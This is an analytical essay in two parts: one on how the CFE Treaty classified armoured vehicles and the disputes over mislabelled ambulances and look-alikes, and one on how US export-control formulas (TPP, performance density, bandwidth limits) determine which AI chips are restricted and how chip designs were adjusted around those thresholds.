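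A cap is arbitrary, because the 101st sampling helicopter would have counted as an attack helicopter even if it was identical to the 100th. A cap also works only when the exempt group is small. One high enough to cover 8,900 tractors would have given NATO very little protection.

The negotiators used a third method for multi-purpose attack helicopters that an owner wanted to convert into combat support helicopters. The owner removed the equipment for guided weapons, certified the result and notified the other parties, which then had 30 days to report an "ambiguity". If any of them did, the conversion was not complete, and the helicopter continued to count as an attack helicopter until the parties resolved the matter.

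The State Department acknowledged that a single government could block a conversion indefinitely by raising an ambiguity and never resolving it. The owner's remedy was to take the case to the Joint Consultative Group. Because the conversion stayed blocked for as long as the disagreement lasted, the owner had a good reason to show inspectors whatever they wanted to see. With look-alikes and ambulances, delay favored the owner instead. The owner left them out of its own count, and in practice they stayed out until somebody persuaded it to include them.

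### From the vehicle park to Vienna

After the treaty entered into force, disputes over a model usually began with an inspection. Inspectors could spend up to 48 hours at a declared site, checking the number, type and model of its equipment against the owner's data. Before leaving, they wrote a factual report, to which their hosts could add comments. The inspectors could record that a vehicle had seats for a squad, but they could not reclassify it.

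Inspectors did not always have a good way to record what they saw. The *Addendum to Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and Related Documents* (1996) lists the rules on photography and the equipment that inspectors could use among the issues that the first review conference left for the Joint Consultative Group. A photograph of a vehicle's interior would have been the obvious evidence in a dispute about seats.

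A dissatisfied government could complain to the owner privately, raise the matter in the Group, or both. Boese reports in *CFE Compliance Report Issued; Treaty Adaptation Talks Continue* that compliance issues had reached the Group by 1998. The Group could not rule that a vehicle was a troop carrier if the owner objected, but it could make the owner explain itself in front of the other 29 parties, which sometimes helped.

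Disputes over how to classify a model were uncommon. Wallner counts 2,351 inspections between the treaty's entry into force and November 1995 and reports only isolated serious difficulties. The complaints he describes from those years concern exports, missing notifications and Russian forces on the flanks, and none concerns the classification of a particular model.

Most of the evidence for the later disputes comes from American compliance reports, which describe the American complaints at length and the replies briefly. In the report for 2010, the U.S. Department of State certified 25 of the 30 parties as compliant, including the United States and all its allies. The other five were Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Other governments may have had complaints about NATO vehicles that these reports do not mention.

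### Look-alikes that disappeared from the data

Russia's longest dispute over look-alikes concerned the MT-LB-U, an MT-LB relative used for command posts and other specialist work, and the IRM, an engineer reconnaissance vehicle. The Soviet Union declared both at signature, and Russia declared them again in its first data exchange, in July 1992. Russia later stopped declaring them and called the earlier entries a technical error.

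The United States rejected this explanation, and the list supports the United States on the IRM, which has an entry among the look-alikes of the BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicle. The U.S. State Department wrote that the MT-LB-U was in the Protocol too, but that name does not appear in the online copy of the *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*. The department may have meant some of the entries under the MT-LB, such as 1W-13-16, which seem to be artillery command vehicles built on the MT-LB-U chassis. If so, the Protocol listed them by version code, and a reader had to know which chassis each code referred to.

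Look-alikes did not count toward the ceilings, so Russia gained no room under them by not declaring these vehicles. It may have gained some privacy, because a declared site included associated storage and training areas where look-alikes were routinely present. A state that did not declare its look-alikes could argue that an area holding nothing else was closed to inspectors. Russia may also have wanted to save paperwork.

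Armenia also stopped declaring its MT-LB-Us. In 2000, inspectors saw several of them at one site, and Armenia's data for 1 January 2001 listed exactly that number. Armenia had declared many more in earlier years, and its forces had not changed much since. The inspection led Armenia to declare the vehicles that inspectors had seen, but apparently not the rest.

A more serious Russian case involved infantry fighting vehicles, which counted toward the treaty's ceiling. According to the U.S. Department of State, Russia reported some of them as look-alikes and later stopped reporting them at all. Because look-alikes did not count, the mislabeling created room under the ceiling.

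### When a troop carrier was an ambulance

Armoured ambulances were easier to misuse than look-alikes. A government could remove a troop carrier from its data by calling it an ambulance, because Article II exempted ambulances without defining them, capping their number or requiring an alteration like the one for the MT-LB. States also had to report look-alikes but not ambulances.

The first review conference referred the problem to the Group in 1996, but a year later Russia still used the exemption to leave more than 180 armoured combat vehicles out of its July data for its flank zones, where its limits were tightest. It could keep only 580 armoured combat vehicles in active units in the revised flank zone. If the omitted vehicles were in that zone, they equalled almost a third of the limit. The number was small for Europe as a whole, and Boese reports that the American government did not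 consider the violations of that period "militarily significant".

Later inspections found BTR-70s and BTR-80s marked as ambulances. The U.S. State Department gave several reasons for doubting them:

- The doors were so small that it was virtually impossible to get a stretcher inside.
- The only change to the vehicles was a painted red cross.
- They stood in line with the other equipment of a motorised rifle battalion.
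- They had replaced personnel carriers that the same units had previously declared.

Although the doors are good evidence about the model, the last two points are better evidence of what the army was doing. A battalion needs a few ambulances, but it doesn't normally replace its troop carriers with them.

From September 2000 Russia maintained that it had solved the problem, although an American-led inspection around Sevastopol had found more questionable ambulances. Russian officials replied that their inspectors often saw larger numbers of ambulances at American and German sites. The United States answered that it objected to the substitution, not the number of ambulances. Since the treaty had no agreed test for an ambulance, neither side could prove its case by looking inside a vehicle. A rule requiring fixed stretcher racks and no seats for a squad would have helped, even if an army could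 have reversed the alteration later.

Ukraine's case ended better. In late 2000 it redesignated about 150 armoured combat vehicles as ambulances, including types that looked unsuitable for the job. A Ukrainian representative admitted that this was a way of dealing with surplus vehicles returning from the internal security forces. The United States raised the matter in May 2001, and Ukraine gave an assurance that no combat unit had swapped its troop carriers for the same number of ambulances. That August it began reporting how many ambulances certain units held, which the 1999 adaptation agreement would have required but the treaty in force did not. The United States then dropped its complaint.

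Ukraine settled the dispute by giving more information, without proving that its vehicles were proper ambulances. The United States accepted this partly because the vehicles did not seem to be replacing troop carriers in combat units. Russia could easily have reported the same kind of information if its ambulances were genuine.

### The MT-LB again

In 2001 Russia sent small numbers of two new MT-LB versions, the Kondor and the Berkut, to Chechnya. The Russian press reported that they had stronger armour and a better engine, and other reports said they could carry a crew of two and a squad of at least eight. Neither appeared in the Protocol. Russian accounts described them as "prime movers" still in testing, much as Soviet negotiators had called the original MT-LB a tractor.

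The U.S. State Department classified the Berkut and the Kondor by the definitions in Article II. The Berkut counted as a personnel carrier because it had a heavy machine gun. The Kondor's 30 mm gun made it an infantry fighting vehicle, which would have put it under a tighter limit.

The department could have reached a different answer by using the list. The Kondor was a version of the MT-LB, so the type rule made it a personnel carrier. It would have counted toward the main ceiling either way, but its bigger gun mattered only under the definition.

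Russia could also have relied on the treaty's exception for research equipment. A company of ten to twelve vehicles was reportedly undergoing military tests in Chechnya, then a war zone. That stretches the ordinary meaning of research, although an army does learn about a vehicle by using it in combat. The United States concluded that it was not yet clear whether Russia had broken any rule and decided to watch the vehicles closely.

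When Russia suspended the treaty in December 2007, inspectors lost the chance to look inside its vehicles. In August 2011 the U.S. Department of State still listed the Russian ambulances, the undeclared look-alikes and the mislabelled infantry fighting vehicles as unresolved, along with Armenia's missing MT-LB-Us.

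## How performance formulas decide which AI chips are controlled

The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. These chips do the arithmetic behind AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, imposed the restrictions in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) and cited China's efforts to modernise its armed forces with civilian technology.

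An exporter has to check each product against the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods that need a licence for some destinations. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips without naming any of them. Whether a chip falls under it depends on two calculated figures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and to some extent on the use its maker markets it for.

### Total processing performance

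The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the whole entry as of February 2025, including this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

*MacTOPS* is how many trillion multiply-accumulate computations the chip can theoretically do each second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts that as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2 in it. An exporter can therefore usually multiply the operations per second listed on a data sheet by the bit length. If the chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their results.

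The *bit length* is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips can handle shorter, less precise numbers faster, typically twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Multiplying the speed by the bit length cancels out this difference. In the Bureau's example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

Three conventions keep people from getting different answers for the same chip, much as the definition of unladen weight did for tanks:

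- The speed is the highest that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure.
- If the chip has a different TPP at different bit lengths, the highest one counts.
- The speed is for "dense" tables of numbers, without the gain some chips get from skipping zeros.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H200 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure includes the gain from skipping zeros. TPP uses the dense figure, which excludes that gain and is half as large, at 989.5 trillion. Using the larger number would give twice the correct TPP.

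| Chip | Dense 16-bit operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 312 trillion | 4,992 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 989.5 trillion | 15,832 |
| Nvidia H200 (2024) | 989.5 trillion | 15,832 |
| AMD MI325X (2024) | 1,300 trillion | 20,800 |

AMD's figure of 1,300 trillion is rounded from 1,307.4 trillion, which gives a TPP of about 20,918. The difference is irrelevant to entry 3A090, whose highest threshold is 4,800, but matters more for a rule with a threshold of 21,000, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

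For some newer chips, TPP varies a lot with bit length. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, has a TPP of about 36,000 at 16 bits and about 54,000 at 4 bits, so the higher figure is its TPP for legal purposes.

### Performance density and the thresholds

Performance density is TPP divided by the *applicable die area* in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count, which in practice means those made in the more advanced factories of the past decade or so. Because memory and older silicon don't count, a designer cannot lower a chip's density by adding a large, cheap die that does very little.

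The H200's die measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

The entry puts chips in two tiers. A chip belongs to a tier if it meets the conditions in any one row:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
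| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Data-centre chips in the lower tier may qualify for an exception that lets the exporter notify the Bureau in advance instead of applying for a licence.

Without the density test, a company could replace one large chip with several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and wire them together. The test makes that harder because small chips that are fast for their size are controlled once their TPP reaches 1,600. The tactic is still possible, since ten chips with a TPP of just under 1,600 together roughly match an H100 on paper.

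A designer can also avoid the entry by using more silicon. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 falls outside it if its dies cover more than 750 square millimetres, about the size of the largest dies on the market. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimetres, or at least four of the largest dies that factories can currently print. Few customers would want to pay for that much silicon at that level of performance.

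### Gaming cards and the word "marketed"

The entry excludes any chip with a TPP below 4,800, whatever its density, if its maker has not "designed or marketed" it for data centres. The exemption protects ordinary graphics cards, which PC gamers buy in large numbers, because they do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,285, which is too high for the exemption. For China, Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D, which has about 10% fewer active cores and a TPP of about 4,700. Its density is about 7.7, so it would be in the upper tier if Nvidia marketed it for data centres.

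This is the same difficulty as with "primarily" in the CFE Treaty's definitions, because the seller controls most of the evidence of purpose. A buyer can put a gaming card in a server regardless of its label. The fixed limit of 4,800 still caps how much computing power each such card can provide.

### When the factory does not know the figures

A foundry, which makes chips that other companies design, may not know how fast a customer's chip will be. In 2024 it emerged that AI processors from Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, contained dies that TSMC, the largest foundry, had made for one of its customers.

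The Bureau's answer was a presumption. In the February 2025 text, a foundry or packaging company had to assume that an advanced logic chip belonged in the upper tier unless it had one of these grounds for thinking otherwise:

- an approved or authorised designer attested to a TPP and density below the thresholds, or
- the foundry, or an approved packaging company, attested that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

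A foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count without knowing what the chip does, by multiplying the die area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. At about 138 million per square millimetre, a common estimate for TSMC's 5-nanometre technology, 30 billion transistors take up about 217 square millimetres. The result tends to be too high. For the H100, it would be about 112 billion transistors, but the chip has 80 billion. In close cases, the foundry can count the transistors in the design file instead.

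The drafters expected this threshold to become outdated. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The text skips 2028, presumably by mistake.) The approved designers are named on a list, so the formula already depends partly on a list, though one of companies rather than chips. A rule of November 2026 has since narrowed the options for designers who are neither approved nor authorised.

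### How Nvidia and the Bureau changed the numbers

The original entry of October 2022 covered only chips that met two thresholds. The first was a processing speed of 4,800, calculated much like today's TPP. The second was an *interconnect* speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes a second. The A100, then the standard chip for AI, scored 4,992 and 600. The later density threshold of 5.92 is also just below the A100's 6.04. Officials seem to have based these figures on the A100, just as the CFE negotiators chose theirs to fit the tanks already in service.

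| Date | Who acted | Number changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Bureau | Set thresholds of 4,800 for processing and 600 for interconnect | A100 and H100 covered |
| November 2022 to early 2023 | Nvidia | Cut interconnect to 400, from 600 on the A100 and 900 on the H100 | A800 and H800 not covered |
| October 2023 | The Bureau | Dropped the interconnect test, kept 4,800, added density and the lower tier | A800 and H800 covered |
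| Late 2023 to early 2024 | Nvidia | Cut TPP from the H100's 15,832 to 2,368, and density from 19.4 to 2.9 | H20 not covered |

The A800 and H800 were the A100 and H100 with slower connections. A chip was controlled only if it met both tests, so Nvidia did not have to reduce the chips' TPP. The H800's TPP was more than three times the threshold.

The slower connections were a handicap because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But engineers could work around this effect of the export control by giving up a modest share of each chip's processing units. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report, it set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, or about 15 per cent, to handle communication.

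The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old tests with the present two tiers. A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more was now controlled regardless of how fast it connected to other chips, so slowing those connections no longer exempted it.

Nvidia responded with three data-centre chips for China, each just below a different threshold. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 per cent below 2,400. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,900, in the range where density matters, but its density of about 3.1 is just under 3.2. The smaller L2 has a TPP of about 1,540, just under 1,600, so its density of more than 5 does not make it a controlled chip.

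The H20 also shows how a designer can lower density without designing a new die. It reportedly uses the same large die as the H100, with many circuits switched off or slowed down. The formula counts the whole die area, including disabled circuits, so the density falls along with the TPP. A chip as fast as the H20 needs a die of more than 740 square millimetres to stay below 3.2, and the H100's die has 814. Under the revised rule, Nvidia therefore had to use a full-sized die to deliver about 15 per cent of the H100's speed.

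Nvidia also gave the H20 the full interconnect speed of 900 gigabytes a second, because the Bureau had stopped measuring it. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20 by letter, without changing the formula.

### What the formula does not measure

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP and performance density, but the H200 has more and faster memory. Nvidia could sell the H200 as a new product because memory often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model.

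A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read nearly all of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, from memory. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, a chip that reads 3,350 gigabytes a second can read them about 48 times a second. It can therefore produce at most about 48 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is.

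| | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 141 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| Most tokens per second for one user, with 70 GB of weights | 48 | 69 | 57 |

By this measure the H20 beats the H100, although it has less than a sixth of its TPP. This somewhat overstates the H20's advantage, because a company that serves many users at once can use each reading of the weights for all of them, which makes arithmetic the bottleneck again. Training also depends heavily on arithmetic. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to a chip's usefulness for training, but a poor one for running models.

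The H200 comes under the entry regardless of this gap, since its TPP is more than three times the threshold. But the gap matters for chips designed to stay below the thresholds, such as the H20, and for any rule meant to rank the chips that exceed them. The Bureau's January 2026 licensing rule therefore sets limits on both memory bandwidth and TPP.

Entry 3A090 measures memory bandwidth only in paragraph c, which covers high-bandwidth memory with more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre but excludes memory packaged with a chip whose main function is processing. The memory in an H20 is well above that figure, so paragraph c would cover it if a Chinese company bought it separately, but not once Nvidia has packaged it with the processor. The CFE Treaty did the opposite with the M106, counting its 107 mm mortar but not the vehicle.

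### The rule of November 2026 on data centres

Until late 2026, a Chinese company could rent time on restricted chips that it could not buy. It already needed a licence to receive such chips outside China, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance that May, but renting time on someone else's chips did not count as an export. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm alert, the Bureau took that position in 2009, when cloud computing was a much smaller business, and repeated it in 2014.

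The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI, following an executive order. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as stopping companies from getting around the existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

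The rule identifies the chips by reference to the control list. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from another law firm, lists what it covers:

- chips under entry 3A090, except the separate memory in paragraph c,
- computers and components under entry 4A090, which covers equipment containing such chips, and
- related ".z" items, products that belong elsewhere on the list, for instance because they use encryption, but contain a chip that meets the thresholds.

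If the Bureau changed the thresholds in 3A090, the data-centre rule would cover a different set of chips. Neither the rule's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes mentions new thresholds. On the February 2025 figures, the rule covers the H100, H200, MI325X, B300, A800 and H800. It does not cover the H20, L20 and L2, unless a separate order adds them.

The Bureau also used TPP to define "significant". The licence requirement applies when the chips' total TPP exceeds 12,000,000, which is equivalent to 758 H200s or about 220 B300s. Chips in several buildings count towards the same total if the sites are linked and share work as a single system.

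DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32.4 million, 2.7 times the limit. Training V3 took about 57 days on these chips, based on the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported. If 757 of the same chips, just under the limit, ran equally efficiently, they would take about five months. This suggests that the threshold would delay a company training a model like V3 rather than stop it. A model that needs a hundred times as much computation would be out of reach under the limit.

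The rule exempts computing for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. The Bureau considers these systems harmless, but they run on the same chips as language models. Unlike an armoured ambulance, which an inspector could check for stretchers, a rack of H200s needs no physical change when a customer switches it from recommending videos to training a language model. The operator would therefore have to monitor what the customer runs or trust what the customer says.

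Data centres that already supplied this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Shortly before the rule appeared, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that China was running short of both chips to rent abroad and cards that comply with the export rules.

### For and against a formula

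The best argument for a formula is that it covers chips that have not been designed yet. The threshold of 4,800 dates from 2022, and it applied to the H200, the MI325X and the B300 as soon as they existed. The Bureau did not have to list them by name, and their makers could not have avoided the threshold by renaming them. The entry covers graphics processors, Google's tensor processing units, custom chips and several other kinds, so a start-up's first product is subject to the same test as Nvidia's. A published threshold also lets a company work out in advance whether it will need a licence.

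The Bureau can also revise its formula far more easily than the CFE parties could revise their lists, because it can issue a new rule without consulting the public or asking other governments. Even so, it took about eleven months to close the gap that allowed sales of the A800, and Chinese companies bought large numbers of A800s and H800s in the meantime.

A formula based on theoretical speed can also misjudge how well a chip performs in practice. The MI325X has a TPP about a third higher than the H200's. But in late 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested the MI300X, an earlier AMD chip with the same peak speed, and found that it generally trained models more slowly than the H100 with AMD's publicly released software. Regulators can tolerate this kind of error because software improves and a chip's peak speed is much easier to establish than its actual speed.

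A more serious problem is that a fixed threshold catches more ordinary products every year as chips get faster. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop computer crossed the export threshold of the time, and Apple made an advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks. The government soon raised the threshold. In 2023 the export threshold similarly caught the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers.

The unit of measurement can also become outdated. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced a new measure of computer speed after the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, agreed that the old one needed revising. The new measure counted only calculations with numbers of 64 bits or more, which suited the scientific computers of the time. AI chips mostly use much shorter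 numbers, and Nvidia has cut back the 64-bit circuits to make room for circuits that handle these. The B300 is therefore far slower than the H100 by the 2006 measure, although it is more than twice as fast at the 16-bit arithmetic that AI uses.

The same could happen to TPP, because it counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. That made sense when models needed 16 bits to work well. Many now run acceptably on 4, and for those models the number of operations matters more than the bit length of each one. A gaming card with a TPP just under 4,800 could do almost 1,200 trillion 4-bit operations a second, more than the H100 does at 16 bits, and still be exempt.

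## Where rules name AI chips as products

Entry 3A090 contains no product names, but American officials were naming chips before the entry existed and have continued to do so. The names have had different legal effects:

| Chips named | Document | Effect of the name | Chips not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Letter to Nvidia, August 2022 | Nvidia needs a licence | Covered if Nvidia makes them and they match the A100 in both speed and connections |
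| H20 | Letter to Nvidia, April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence | Covered if they match the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination |
| Ascend 910B, 910C, 910D | Guidance on Huawei, May 2025 | Users should presume that someone broke US export rules to make the chip | Covered if a Chinese company designed them and they meet the thresholds in 3A090 |
| H200, MI325X | Licensing rule, January 2026 | None, because the names are only examples | Eligible if they are below two limits |

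In all four cases, officials also described the chips they had not named.

### Letters to a single company

The Bureau can tell a company by letter that it needs a licence to export a particular product. The requirement applies at once and binds only that company. The Bureau doesn't have to publish the letter, so outsiders usually learn of one when a publicly traded company has to warn its investors.

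Nvidia received such a letter on 26 August 2022. Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* reproduces the company's securities filing. The letter covered exports to China and Russia of the A100, the forthcoming H100 and any system containing either. It also covered any future Nvidia chip that reached thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100" in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips.

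Nvidia therefore could not have avoided the letter's restrictions by renaming the A100. But a chip had to match the A100 in both respects to be covered. The public rule issued six weeks later had the same gap, which let Nvidia sell the A800.

The government avoided that mistake with the H20. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* quotes Nvidia's statement that from 9 April 2025 it needed a licence for the H20 and any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". A chip that matched the H20 on either kind of bandwidth therefore needed a licence. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

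The limit described as "the H20's memory bandwidth" was probably much lower than the H20's actual 4,000 gigabytes a second. Intel reportedly told its Chinese customers that month that it needed a licence for chips with 1,400 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 of interconnect bandwidth, or 1,700 of the two combined. Nvidia later made a gaming card for China, the RTX 5090 D V2, with a memory bandwidth of 1,344, which is consistent with a limit of 1,400. If Intel's reported figures are right, anyone who took the H20's bandwidth as the limit would have overestimated it by a factor of almost three.

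The letter took effect faster than any public rule could have, but because it came without warning, Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on stock and orders for the H20, which it had designed to comply with the published thresholds. It eventually recorded a charge of $4.5 billion. In August 2025 the government began granting licences for some H20 sales.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) applies to people anywhere in the world who use Chinese AI chips. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, store, finance or service an item covered by US export rules if they know that someone has broken, or is about to break, those rules in connection with the item.

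The Bureau reasoned that a Chinese designer of advanced chips almost certainly relies on American design software, or on a factory with American equipment. The designer therefore probably needed one US licence to send its design files to the factory and another to get the finished chips back. If it had neither, a customer who installs the chips may also be breaking the law, for which the penalties include fines and prison.

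The guidance applies this presumption to three chips by name, Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The list is "illustrative", and the warning covers any Chinese company's chip that meets the thresholds in 3A090. The law firm Crowell & Moring likewise told its clients that the presumption extended to similar Chinese chips.

The names still help, because a buyer in Malaysia may not have a reliable data sheet from which to calculate a Huawei chip's TPP. For the three named chips, the Bureau has done the calculation. Naming the chips also makes it harder for the buyer to claim later that they didn't know there was a problem. The buyer can still ask the supplier for proof that the licences exist, and the Bureau promised not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip only to test what it can do.

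A list like this goes out of date quickly. In September 2025 Huawei announced the Ascend 950, with about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or a TPP of about 8,000. The chip is not on the May 2025 list, though the thresholds cover it. The list also misspells the Ascend 910D, one of its three entries, as "Ascent 910D". The error probably wouldn't help anyone win a case, partly because the thresholds would cover the chip under any spelling.

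### The licensing rule of January 2026

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. It then began to consider applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Its press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) described these chips as "the Nvidia H200, AMD MI325X, and similar chips".

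The Bureau of Industry and Security names the two chips in the introduction to its rule, but not in the regulation itself. If the H200's TPP had been 22,000, the chip would not have qualified.

The introduction also limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule appeared on 15 January 2026. That would have fixed the set of eligible chips, much as the CFE Protocol listed the types that existed at signature. But the regulation omits this condition, so a company that launched a chip in March could reasonably argue that it qualified.

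On 14 January, the day after the Bureau issued the rule, President Trump signed a proclamation imposing a 25 per cent tariff on certain chips. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) is the official text. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a law firm's summary, gives two bands:

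- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, or
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both licensing limits? | In a tariff band? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
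| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that only the H200 and the MI325X met both the licensing limits and the tariff criteria. So although the tariff is written as a formula, it works as a list of two products. The band for the MI325X is so narrow that the chip would fall just outside it if its TPP were calculated from AMD's rounded speed, which gives exactly 20,800. Renaming a chip doesn't avoid the tariff, but a small change in its memory could. The bands are also no easier for a customs officer to apply than any other formula.

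The tariff explains why the licensing rule applies only to exports from the United States. Factories in Taiwan make these chips, so Nvidia has to bring them into the United States, and pay the tariff, before it can send them to China. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, another law firm alert, notes that US law forbids charging a fee for an export licence. The tariff may be a way around that ban.

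### What the rule leaves to judgement

A chip below both limits does not automatically get a licence. The exporter must also certify, with evidence, that

- the chips sent to China will amount to no more than half of what it has sold for use in the United States, measured in TPP,
- the sales will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from American customers,
- no military or blacklisted user will get the chips or use them remotely,
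- the buyer screens its own customers and keeps the chips physically secure, and
- an independent American laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves.

Even then, officials can refuse.

The laboratory chooses a sample from each batch and checks that its TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the figures in the application. It must have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The Bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

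The volume cap also relies mostly on numbers. It applies to each chip separately, and the rule identifies a chip by five figures rather than by name: the four that the laboratory checks, plus peak power consumption. If Nvidia sold China an H200 with slightly less memory, that would, on a plain reading, be a different chip. It would have no American sales, so its allowance would be zero. The cap therefore discourages special versions for China, though the missing condition about commercial availability would have ruled them out more directly. An exporter also has to explain any change to a model's specifications since launch, so it cannot quietly sell a faster chip under an old name.

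CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, about 85 per cent of them to American customers, which would allow it to sell 850,000 to China. Including AMD's chips, the total allowed for China was equivalent to nearly 900,000 H200s, more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026.

One gap in the formula is technical. "Total DRAM bandwidth" excludes memory that a chip reaches over its interconnect, as long as the maker counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth, which the rule does not limit. In theory, a designer could move part of a chip's memory behind the interconnect to keep total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500. The H20 letter's reported limit of 1,700 on the two bandwidths combined would have prevented this.

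Critics have focused on the size of the allowance and on the promises that nobody can check. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, notes that an American company with a late order might complain, but a chip factory has no reason to report how it divided its capacity. Once the chips are in China, the Bureau has little leverage over a buyer that breaks its word. Refusing future sales is a weak threat if the buyer already has several hundred thousand chips. CNAS doubted that exporters could honestly certify that they were taking no capacity from American customers, because TSMC's chief executive had said demand for its advanced production was about three times the supply.

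The government's case is partly commercial. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, said in its press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for export bans to build up Huawei. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations replied that no policy of selling AI chips to China could be at once "permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security".

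The rule has so far not led to the large sales both sides expected. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China was also deciding case by case, and by August it had let ByteDance and Tencent import some, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Betz reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter and then stopped. At about $30,000 each, the price implied by IAPS's estimate of the tariff revenue, that is roughly 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the allowance. Nvidia's chief executive gave no reason for the halt, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

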